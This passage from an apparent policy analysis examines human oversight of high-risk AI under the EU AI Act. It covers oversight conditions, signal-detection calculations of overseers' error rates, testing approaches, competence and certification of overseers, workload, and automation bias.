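The recruiter lacks **epistemic access**. The overseer has to know roughly what the system is doing, which risks are present, how she can intervene and what would happen if she did. Sometimes she also needs social or cultural knowledge that no interface supplies. The provider could help with explanations, logs, and a tool that picks out the outputs most in need of review. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input. In the career-break case the input matters most. A recruiter who sees only a score of 31 learns little, but one who sees that the tool has treated two years at home with a child as missing data might well become suspicious.

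**Self-control** means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion, drugs or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues regard oversight of a fleet of driverless vehicles as ineffective if it is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The deployer sets working hours, but the provider decides whether the product requires hours of passive watching, and can let the overseer slow the system down.

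**Fitting intentions** means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks while giving suitable weight to other interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the power, knowledge and self-control to overturn every high ranking of a person of colour. A less extreme case is a personnel manager who must guard against unfairness but also invite only the candidates who look best. Sterz and colleagues find hardly any equivalent of this condition in the Act. Providers can do little about either case, though software design has some influence. If the software requires a written report for every override but nothing for agreement, an overseer may let a bad output stand because she cannot easily explain what is wrong with it. Asking for reasons in a random sample of overrides and agreements would remove that incentive.

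Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the conditions of power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. The recruiter who could not have known about the fault is therefore not morally to blame for the 300 rejections, whatever her job description says. They warn against applying this directly to legal liability.

The conditions help an assessor find where oversight fails, but they do not set a threshold for passing. Each is a matter of degree, and the definitions use words such as "sufficient". The paper deliberately leaves open how much is enough in a given case, because overseers need different amounts of power and knowledge for different systems. Sterz and colleagues read Article 14(1) as setting a minimum level of effectiveness, and they warn the standards committee that a court could therefore find that measures built to a standard still fall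 short of the law.

### Sensitivity and readiness to intervene

An overseer can fail because she can't tell good outputs from bad ones, or because she intervenes too rarely or too often. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two problems separately. Gaube and colleagues apply it to oversight by describing the overseer as someone who gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on.

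Suppose every output makes the recruiter suspicious to some degree. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Her sensitivity is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong outputs and of correct ones. Her readiness to intervene depends on how suspicious she must be before she overturns an output. If she lowers this threshold, she catches more errors but also overturns more correct outputs.

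In this invented example, the tool gives 1,000 answers, each "invite" or "reject", and 100 are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, overturning a wrong one corrects it and overturning a right one creates an error.

A recruiter who is eager to overrule the tool catches 80% of its 100 errors but also overturns 20% of its 900 correct answers. She misses 20 errors and introduces 180 new ones, which leaves 200 wrong answers, twice as many as the tool produced by itself.

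If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct answers overturned),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the eager recruiter this gives 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. Now take a cautious recruiter with the same sensitivity who catches only half of the errors. Because z(50%) is 0, the share of correct answers she overturns must have a z of −1.68, which corresponds to about 4.6%. She misses 50 errors and adds about 42, so about 92 answers are wrong.

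The eager recruiter is therefore worse than no overseer, while the cautious one is slightly better. But this comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad. The last two columns of the table count each uncorrected error as 5 or 10 times as bad as an overturned correct answer.

| | Errors left standing | Correct answers overturned | Total wrong | Harm at 5 to 1 | Harm at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
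| No overseer | 100 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Eager recruiter | 20 | 180 | 200 | 280 | 380 |
| Cautious recruiter | 50 | about 42 | about 92 | about 292 | about 542 |

The eager recruiter becomes the better choice when leaving one of the tool's errors uncorrected is more than about 4.6 times as bad as introducing a new one. That could be true if most of the tool's errors are wrongful rejections and most of hers are unnecessary invitations, since the applicant loses a job in the first case and the employer loses an hour in the second. It would not be true of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans if the doctor's overrides mostly dismiss real bleeds.

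If both kinds of mistake count equally, the recruiter makes the fewest by being even more cautious about overturning answers. At the same sensitivity, the minimum is about 82 wrong answers, which she reaches by catching only about 32% of the errors and overturning about 1.6% of the correct answers. If missing an error counts ten times as much as overturning a correct answer, the best threshold is close to the eager recruiter's. Measurement cannot settle which threshold to use, because the choice depends on how bad each mistake is for the people it affects, and who may make that choice is a separate dispute.

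A provider can influence both quantities. Requiring a supervisor's signature for every override makes people more cautious, and a bright warning probably makes them more eager to override, but neither helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, as better information can. If the recruiter caught 80% of the errors and overturned only 4.6% of the correct answers, about 62 answers would be wrong. A test that measures only the share of errors caught would rate her no higher than the eager recruiter, so a standard that requires this figure should also require the share of correct answers overturned.

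The eager recruiter also leaves 200 answers in 1,000 wrong however accurate the tool is, as long as her two rates stay the same. She improves the results of a tool that gets 300 wrong and worsens those of a tool that gets 100 wrong. Article 15 requires providers to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, but the more accurate a system is, the harder it is for an overseer to improve its results.

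### Checklists and experiments

The Joint Research Centre expects standards to set criteria for testing oversight with people, but it does not specify what such a criterion would look like. In the risk management part of its brief, it asks that providers show through testing, with suitable "metrics and thresholds", that their measures are effective. Oversight is one of those measures, but the part on oversight gives no metric. Based on the figures above, a minimal criterion would specify the share of errors caught, the share of correct answers overturned, the set of cases and the workload.

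In their position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect assessment practice to settle somewhere between checklists and experiments. Typical checklist items would be that the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, that she has received adequate training, and that a stop button exists. Ineffective oversight could pass all of these checks, including that of the recruiter who missed 300 wrongful rejections.

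*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) shows how easily oversight ends up being assessed by checklist. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues translate the Act's requirements into verification activities and class each one as a control, which examines processes and documents, or a test, which produces evidence about behaviour. They list several tests for robustness, including stress testing and simulated attacks, but all seven of their checks for human agency and oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take control of the system at any time, which corresponds to the ability reading.

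Janssen (2026) argues in the technical report *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that an ordinary log cannot show whether a person was able to intervene. The log shows what the system did and when, but not whether anyone had the authority to override it at that moment or how many minutes were left. Janssen proposes recording both and has designed an experiment with three expert panels to test whether richer records lead to more correct findings, but reports no results yet. The argument about ordinary logs is convincing without those results, because such logs lack the necessary information.

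Checklists are inexpensive, and a small firm can complete one. A detailed checklist can also reveal problems. Gaube and colleagues wrote a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two designated overseers might each rely on the other. But it is hard to decide how many items to include. Langer and colleagues note that one could keep adding items about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift without end.

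An experiment would have people oversee the system for a set period and record whether they notice faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. A provider could also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining a score, and keep the one people perform better with.

Test results depend heavily on both the subjects and the tasks. Before the sale the provider has no access to its customers' recruiters, so it would have to find similar people, and results from experienced recruiters may not hold for a trainee. Planting many errors saves time, but people who meet an error in every second file will probably be more suspicious than they are at work, where most outputs are fine. A tester also learns little from a half-hour session about how attentive people are at the end of a long afternoon.

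Testing human oversight also takes a lot of time. Suppose the provider tests one recruiter on a realistic mix in which 10% of the outputs are wrong. Including 20 errors requires 200 applications, which take almost 17 hours to review at five minutes each. If she catches 16 of the 20, her measured rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 58% and 92%. A useful result requires testing many more people. Langer and colleagues add that such studies require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results may not transfer from one setting to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them after software updates or staff changes.

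They suggest combining the two, with an experiment when a checklist does not give a sufficiently clear result. But in the career-break case the checklist gives a clear, wrong result, so no experiment would follow. It might be better to require an experiment when the possible harm is severe or when the provider relies on oversight to control it. If a provider states in its risk file that a recruiter will catch the tool's mistakes, it should have to show that recruiters do. The deployer could then run much smaller checks by planting errors for its own staff to catch, and AESIA's "forced error" mode could be used for this.

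Having no testable standard also has drawbacks. Langer and colleagues warn that small businesses would remain unsure whether they comply and might give up on AI systems as a result. Almost any arrangement could also count as compliant, because an auditor reviewing it afterwards can always find reasons why it was the best one possible.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Every calculation so far assumes that somebody knows which outputs are wrong. For a brain scan, a later scan may show whether the output was right. In recruitment there is often no such check, because the employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Without knowing the correct answer, a tester can't tell whether an override corrected an error or caused one.

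An assessor can measure an overseer's performance without knowing who the best candidate is by planting faults that anyone would count as errors. If a tester changes only an application's file format, its score should not change, so an overseer who accepts a drop to zero has missed an error. Two applications that differ only in a first name should also get the same score. This works only for faults that somebody has thought of.

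Other substitutes measure something slightly different. If a panel of experienced recruiters votes on the right answer, the test measures whether the overseer agrees with other recruiters, including their prejudices. Job performance reviews can serve as the answer key for people who were hired, but they leave out everyone the tool rejected, who have the most to lose.

Fairness is the hardest case, because people disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once. Suppose one group of applicants has less formal experience on average. A recruiter who wants equal invitation rates for both groups will overturn some rejections that a colleague who wants the same experience threshold for everyone will leave alone, and each will consider the other's decisions in those cases wrong. A tester can count errors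 only after somebody has chosen a definition, and that choice is a value judgement. A standard could at least require the provider to state which definition its test used, so that a deployer or regulator could see what "80% of errors caught" refers to.

### Whether people can do what the policies ask

All this assumes that suitable people with a good enough interface can oversee a system. Green (2021) doubts this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He compared what these policies expect of people with research on how people behave, and concluded that the vast majority of the research contradicts those expectations.

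Some of his evidence concerns people who trust a system too much. Police officers in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several American jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they frequently treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. In signal detection terms these judges resemble the eager recruiter. They intervene readily but don't single out the algorithm's mistakes, so more freedom to override would not help.

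The usual remedies also work poorly. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and seeing how a model worked made them worse at spotting its errors. He also draws on an older observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the "ironies of automation", that organisations adopt a system because it outperforms their staff and then ask the same staff to check it, which is harder than the original job.

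Green's second objection is political. If people can't provide the protection that a policy promises, the promise makes it easier to adopt a bad system and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, all three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, but also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green concludes that an overseer's presence should not make an algorithm acceptable if nobody would trust it without one. The EDPS similarly says that including a human is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful outcomes.

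Green himself mentions a counterexample in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. He considers it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight, though he doubts that training and design could fully solve the problem.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining them improved performance when the person was better than the AI, and worsened it when the AI was better.

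That average measures synergy, so it is less relevant to Article 14 than it may seem. A recruiter who is better than the tool can make its results much safer by correcting them, even if the pair does worse than she would alone. The finding for cases where the AI was better is more relevant, because there the person made the AI's results worse. The experiments predate today's systems, but if systems have improved faster than the people who check them, such cases have become more common. Gaube and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Tobias Rieger and others, note that oversight can itself introduce errors. They also list the long-term loss of the overseer's own skills as an unsolved problem.

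#### Designing around the overseer's limits

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024) that institutions should expect overseers to fail, through incompetence or bad incentives, and should limit the damage by design. Democracies treat public officials the same way, giving them power and building in checks on its use.

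Gaube and colleagues, including Laux, describe what such a design might contain. In their hospital example, no single person or group has to catch everything. A radiologist corrects individual reports while a clinical safety officer watches for trends across many patients. If a pattern emerges, a governance committee can restrict the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead can suspend it. In the career-break case, a colleague who compared rejection rates every month for applicants with and without a gap would probably have found the fault after a few weeks.

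Software can also make the person's task easier. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that return a set of possible answers, which contains the right one with a probability fixed in advance. The system decides when the set has only one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. For certain tasks, joint accuracy was higher when people could choose only from that set. This lets people spend their time on doubtful cases, but they no longer see the system's confident mistakes, and the career-break fault may well have produced confident rejections.

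Gaube and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and do not measure whether several layers prevent more harm than one. The person making the monthly comparison can also make mistakes, and the comparison would have come too late for applicants in the first few weeks. The deployer is responsible for most of the layers, though a provider could supply the monthly figures in a built-in report.

Green and Laux both propose institutional remedies, although Green uses "human oversight" only for a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. Under Green's proposal, a public agency would have to justify in writing why it wants the algorithm, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using it. Laux would keep fallible human overseers and add checks on them, while Green would not allow the system to be used in the decision until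 someone has shown that the oversight is effective. A harmonised standard could meet part of Green's demand by requiring providers to test oversight with people before the sale, but it cannot give the public a vote on whether an employer or an authority should use the system.

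## Who counts as a competent overseer

A provider cannot test oversight with suitable people until someone defines who is suitable. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but the Act does not define any of these terms. Article 14(5) also requires competence, training and authority of the people who confirm biometric matches. The word "necessary" ties these requirements to the system being overseen, so a recruiter can be competent to oversee one ranking tool but not another.

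### Competence and training

Article 26(2) lists both training, which the employer provides, and competence, which is what the person can do afterwards. CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a draft standard for a different job, defines competence as the "demonstrated ability to apply knowledge, skills and attitudes for achieving observable results". On that definition, a certificate of attendance does not make a recruiter competent. Because the article also lists training, a recruiter who could already spot every mistake the ranking tool makes would still need it. This is a little strict, but a regulator can easily check whether someone has been trained.

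Competence has several parts, and a person can have one without the others. For example, a radiologist with 20 years' experience might use a tool that flags bleeding in brain scans. The tool often misses bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery, because its training data contained few such patients, and nobody has told her. She could find these bleeds herself, but she has 80 scans to read, so she concentrates on the flagged ones and looks only briefly at the rest. This is a sensible use of her time for most patients, but it is dangerous for those who have had surgery. She knows the domain very well but lacks one fact about the system, which the provider could have displayed whenever a scan contained surgical clips.

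The technician who maintains a hospital's scan-reading tool knows its weak spots but cannot read a scan, so he cannot correct the tool's outputs. He can still notice that it has flagged a third fewer scans since the last update, and he may well be the first to do so. How much domain knowledge an overseer needs therefore depends on the oversight measure. If a provider required a medical degree for every oversight role, the hospital would have to exclude the technician from work he does well.

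Knowing about a weakness is also different from recognising it in a particular case. A recruiter may have read in the manual that the ranking tool handles career breaks badly, yet still miss a break on the second page of a CV and approve the rejection. An employer can test knowledge of the manual with a questionnaire, but can test recognition only with real or planted cases.

It is uncertain how far training improves the skill. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, in novices or in experts. Anyone who claims that a course does better should have to show that it did not simply make people more suspicious. A course that turned the cautious recruiter of the earlier example into the eager one would raise the share of errors she caught by 30 percentage points without making her better at telling right answers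 from wrong ones. A fair evaluation would therefore also report the share of correct answers that people overturned before the course, after it, and again some months later.

### The 2026 change to AI literacy

Article 4 of the Act sets a separate training duty, which has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. Its original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The Commission wanted to drop this duty and have governments encourage companies instead. In March 2026 Parliament voted to keep a weaker duty on companies, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

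The final text of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted in July 2026, follows Parliament's approach. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators explain in the recitals that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and was a particular burden on smaller ones. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must recommend common objectives.

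The Omnibus did not amend Article 26(2), so an employer that uses the ranking tool will still have to assign a recruiter with the necessary competence. It cannot defend a poor choice by citing Article 4, because the sentence there about not guaranteeing a level refers only to the literacy duty. However, Article 26 will not apply to recruitment systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, only the weaker of the two duties, the literacy duty, is in force, and an employer can meet it with a general AI course that never mentions the tool its recruiters use.

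### Authority and time

A clerk in a benefits office uses a system that scores applications. She has completed the training, knows that the score is unreliable for people with irregular earnings, and notices such a case. Under the office's rules, she can accept the score with one click, but to depart from it she must fill in a form and wait a day for her supervisor's written consent. The provider has built a working override button, so the product is not at fault. One of the assumptions about oversight that the EDPS examines is that human operators have the authority to decide.

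The office might say that the supervisor is the real overseer. In that case he needs the competence and the training, but he sees only the cases she sends him, so he never hears of a wrong score she lets through.

Such rules are meant to prevent the harm that unchecked discretion can do. The American judges in Green's review overrode release recommendations more harshly for Black defendants. But the office could control discretion without making it harder to object than to agree, for example by having the supervisor check a random sample of all the clerk's decisions. Or the clerk could suspend the score immediately while the supervisor decides. If the score takes effect while she waits for an answer, she can only make a suggestion, so this seems a reasonable test of her authority.

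The consent rule also takes time, which is the main form of support an overseer needs. The number of files she can properly handle in a day is

files per day = working time ÷ (review time + share overridden × extra time per override).

Suppose an overseer works 420 minutes a day, needs 7 minutes to review a file, overrides 10% of the scores and spends an extra 20 minutes on each override. Overrides add an average of 2 minutes per file, so she can handle 420 ÷ (7 + 2), or about 46 files a day. If the office expects 60, she can either cut her review time to 5 minutes or stop overriding scores. If the office simplified the form so that an override took only an extra 5 minutes, she could handle 56.

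Offices buy such systems to save staff time, and review uses up part of the saving. Griesel and Matschak (2025) make a similar point about the Act as a whole in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*. They find it unclear how an application built to gain efficiency by deciding autonomously can meet such intensive requirements.

### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

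Qualified overseers can still make poor decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment that the Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as job and loan applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 4.30 euros, which an imaginary project tripled, and decided how much to repay. The researchers therefore knew how each applicant had performed.

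They used these results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" systems took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems received neither characteristic and were less accurate, at about 85% instead of 91% to 92%. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair system and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told those with advice which kind of system they had, and warned those with a generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

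The professionals gave little weight to the advice. Even when the system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following either system. They were also no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic system turned it into a bias against women. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

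Before the choices began, Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences affected their choices equally in all three groups. The researchers conclude that people overrode the fair system in part to favour applicants they already preferred. Their data support this, but also show that the advice did not strengthen those preferences, as some researchers had feared it would.

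The EU Policy Lab's summary for the Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and "may even perpetuate it". The first claim follows from the results, but the second needs qualification. People using the generic system largely ignored its advice, so they probably discriminated less against women than the system would have done by itself, but they also lost the benefit of its correct advice.

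The most uncomfortable detail for employers is that these participants had much the same background that a job advertisement for an overseer would ask for. About 94% had a university education, 44% had more than five years' experience and 55% often used decision-support systems at work. An employer could learn more by giving candidates pairs of applications that differ only in gender or nationality and checking whether they treat the two applications differently. Since German participants tended to prefer German applicants and Italian participants preferred Italian ones, it might also help to avoid a team of overseers who all share one background.

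Choosing fair-minded people may not be enough. The researchers held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and they complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers are a small group, and the experiment used sums and small payments instead of real jobs. It also had no group trained as overseers, so it does not show whether training would have helped.

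### What a standard for providers can reach

A provider can describe the recruiter it designed the product for, even though it does not choose the recruiter. When the oversight draft was still part of a larger document, VDE reported that the draft would cover what the instructions for use must contain, including competency requirements for the designated people. The current draft also has a part on training material.

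Such a description has some legal force. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include the "specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the instructions say that only recruiters who have passed a set of practice cases may use the ranking tool, a deployer that gives it to an untrained temp is using it outside its intended purpose and breaching Article 26(1). The provider still has some responsibility, because Article 14(2) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee that an employer short of staff might do this. The provider could have the software withhold rankings until the user has passed the practice cases, although it could not prevent a colleague from logging in with the same password.

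| Part of the phrase | What the provider can supply | What depends on the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | A statement of the qualifications it assumed | Hiring and pay |
| Knowledge of the system's limits | Known weak spots, in the manual and on the screen | Whether staff have time to read them |
| Skill at spotting errors | Practice cases with planted faults | Regular practice and feedback |
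| Authority | A working override function | Whether staff may use it without consent |
| Time | Measured review time per output | Workload and shifts |
| Protection from blame | Records of what the overseer saw and when | Discipline and dismissal |

Providers may be tempted to write an overseer profile that asks for too little or too much. A provider that wants to sell to everyone might ask only for "basic computer skills". One that fears lawsuits might ask for a specialist with ten years' experience who checks every output with full attention, which would shift the blame for any error to the customer. A standard could counter both by requiring the provider to test the product with people who match the profile. A loose profile would then produce poor test results, and an unrealistic one would make the test expensive or impossible to staff.

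The Omnibus may later extend what standards can do. A new passage in Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply jointly with the sector laws in Annex I and with Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Section 3 contains the duties of deployers, so such a standard could in principle cover the overseer's employer.

### EN 18274 and the certification of people

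JTC 21 has already written one standard on the competence of people who work with AI. It covers professional AI ethicists, who advise organisations on the ethical issues of AI systems. The enquiry on the draft closed in December 2025, and BSI's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026) lists the published version as EN 18274:2026.

The draft sets out 11 competences, such as ethical reasoning and stakeholder management, and lists the intended outcomes, knowledge and skills for each. Ethicists must demonstrate their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by showing that they can carry out the tasks. This template would suit overseers quite well. For the radiologist, the outcome might be that she finds most of the bleeds the tool misses. She would need to know the tool's weak spots and be able to read unflagged scans from patients who have had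 surgery.

But the ethicist's job is very different from the overseer's. CEN describes ethicists as advisers and leaves final decisions to the organisation's leadership, whereas an overseer who can only advise is in the same position as the clerk. The draft also aims for competences that remain valid as technology changes, but an overseer's most important knowledge concerns one product and may be out of date after the next update. Nor does the draft specify how proficient an ethicist must be, which is the main thing a deployer needs to know about an overseer whose job is to catch errors.

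CEN intends the ethicist standard as a basis for a certification scheme. In certification of persons, an independent body examines an individual against published criteria and issues a certificate that expires after some years. ISO/IEC 17024 sets the rules for such bodies. Certifying overseers would give employers evidence of competence that they could not easily produce themselves, and overseers could take their certificates to new jobs.

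Welding may be a better model than ethics for certifying overseers. A welder's certificate specifies the process, material and position it covers, and it lapses if the welder stops doing that work. An overseer's certificate could similarly cover one type of system, such as tools that rank job applicants, and require a short test on the specific product whenever the overseer changes employer or the provider releases a major update. A certificate does not cover working conditions, though, so the benefits clerk could pass every examination and still need her supervisor's consent.

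### Blame without control

An overseer without enough authority or time may still be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator nearest to a highly automated system absorbs the moral and legal blame, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. She developed the idea from accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems they were using.

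A death in Arizona in 2018 shows both the force of the idea and its limits. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was crossing the road. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to take over. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. But the operator was not simply a scapegoat, since federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip and could have seen Herzberg in time if she had been watching the road. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' complacency. The company had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

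Oversight is partly meant to make somebody answerable. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) lists accountability as one of three ways the literature links oversight to fairness, because oversight assigns responsibility to natural persons. AESIA likewise places final responsibility for a system's actions on people at the provider and the deployer. This works well when the responsible person is the manager who set the workload, but badly when she is the clerk at the end of the process, who had seven minutes and no power to depart from the score.

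Better documentation of competence could make it easier to blame the overseer. If an employer can produce a competence profile that the recruiter matches, a signed training record and a certificate, it has a strong argument that any mistake was her own. A standard can offset this a little by requiring records of her authority and available time, as Janssen proposes, and of how many files she had that day. Those records could support her case as easily as her employer's. Whether the employer may dismiss her for a missed error is a matter for employment law.

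### Workload and the limits of standards

Trade unions would object if the oversight standard fixed the number of files an overseer reviews per day. In its policy brief *Trade unions in standardisation-setting* (2025), industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial unions, says that standards should deal only with technical issues and that private technical bodies should not dictate social rights and labour conditions. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, likewise insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate or interfere with workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining.

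Unions are concerned about who decides. Employers and unions negotiate working time, and workers can vote or strike over the result, whereas a standards committee consists mostly of people whose organisations can afford to send them. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for all its standards work and about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees, according to its slides in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). It can submit a formal opinion on a draft, but this does not affect the vote, and the slides describe the right as having "limited teeth". ETUC has also opposed an international standard on technology in personnel work, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Proposal for an ISO standard on AI in Human Resource Management*. Social Europe's *Democracy must set the standard* argues that AI at work needs political decisions in which workers have a voice.

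This position creates a difficulty for oversight. Whether a recruiter catches errors depends heavily on how many files she has, so a standard that never mentions workload omits one of the main conditions for oversight to work. The unions do support standards that make work safer. ETUC's slides give the standard for emergency stop devices as an example, and Article 14 requires a stop button. JTC 21 has not always avoided employment matters either. Its ethicist draft requires a contract that secures the ethicist's independence, which is a term of employment if the ethicist is on the payroll.

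One solution is for the standard to treat review speed as a property of the product. It would require the provider to measure how well people oversee the system at different speeds and publish the results, rather than limit how many files a recruiter may handle. In an invented example, testers catch 80% of planted errors at eight files an hour and 55% at fifteen. The provider would then state the fastest speed at which it still relies on the recruiter to control the risk. An employer that demanded fifteen files an hour when the instructions assume eight would be departing from the conditions of use, and a regulator could act on that.

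Unions may still dislike a published speed, because an employer could turn it into a target and expect eight files an hour from a trainee on her first day. Providers would also have a commercial reason to choose tests that make their product look fast. It would help if the standard fixed how speed is measured and left the number to negotiation. Article 2(11) of the Act allows for this, since it permits national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers. In a workplace without a union or works council, however, nobody would negotiate, and the provider's figure would probably become the rule.

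## Automation bias and what a standard can require about it

An overseer with enough skill, time and authority may still accept a wrong output because it came from a machine. Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act calls this tendency automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that they know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. To require more than awareness, the drafters of a standard need to know how to recognise the bias and which remedies work.

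### What counts as automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Suppose the ranking tool recommends rejecting an applicant because she lacks a required licence, but the licence appears on the second page of her CV. A recruiter shows automation bias by not reading that page because the recommendation seems conclusive, or by seeing the licence and trusting the recommendation anyway. A recruiter who reads the whole file carefully and misjudges it has made an ordinary mistake.

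Automation bias produces two kinds of error, a distinction that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) takes from human factors research. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as this recruiter does. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as a radiologist may when she looks only briefly at scans her tool has passed as normal. An interface can help prevent errors of commission by showing contradictory evidence next to the advice. Errors of omission are harder to design against because the system has flagged nothing for the person to question.

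Automation bias is closely related to complacency, which usually means that people stop monitoring a machine because it has worked well so far. Automation bias concerns what they do with the machine's advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which traced both to the way people divide their attention. People skip their own checks most often when they are under heavy mental load, so a benefits clerk with 60 files a day is more at risk than a colleague with 30.

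Relying on a machine is often sensible. If a tool reads driving licences correctly 99 times in 100, a recruiter who doesn't check each one is probably using her time well. Whether her reliance is excessive depends on how accurate the tool is, how long a check takes and how much harm an error does. A low override rate does not prove automation bias, because a perfect overseer of a tool that is right 95% of the time would override only 5% of its outputs.

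Laux and Ruschemeier describe algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, as trusting an algorithm's opinion less than a person's even when the algorithm is more accurate. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment came close to this when they gave little weight to advice that would have earned most of them more money. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the two tendencies cancel each other out and find no settled answer.

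People may also agree with a machine only when it tells them what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. They found no evidence that people followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. In the second experiment, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted a stereotype about a group. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not show that pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert. A warning about trusting machines would do little for a recruiter who follows advice only when it fits her prejudices, and a test that measured only her average reliance on the tool could miss the problem.

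### What "remain aware" requires

The official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be enabled, "as appropriate and proportionate", to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely or over-rely on a system's output. This applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as the ranking tool. The provision does not require the tendency to be absent, or even small.

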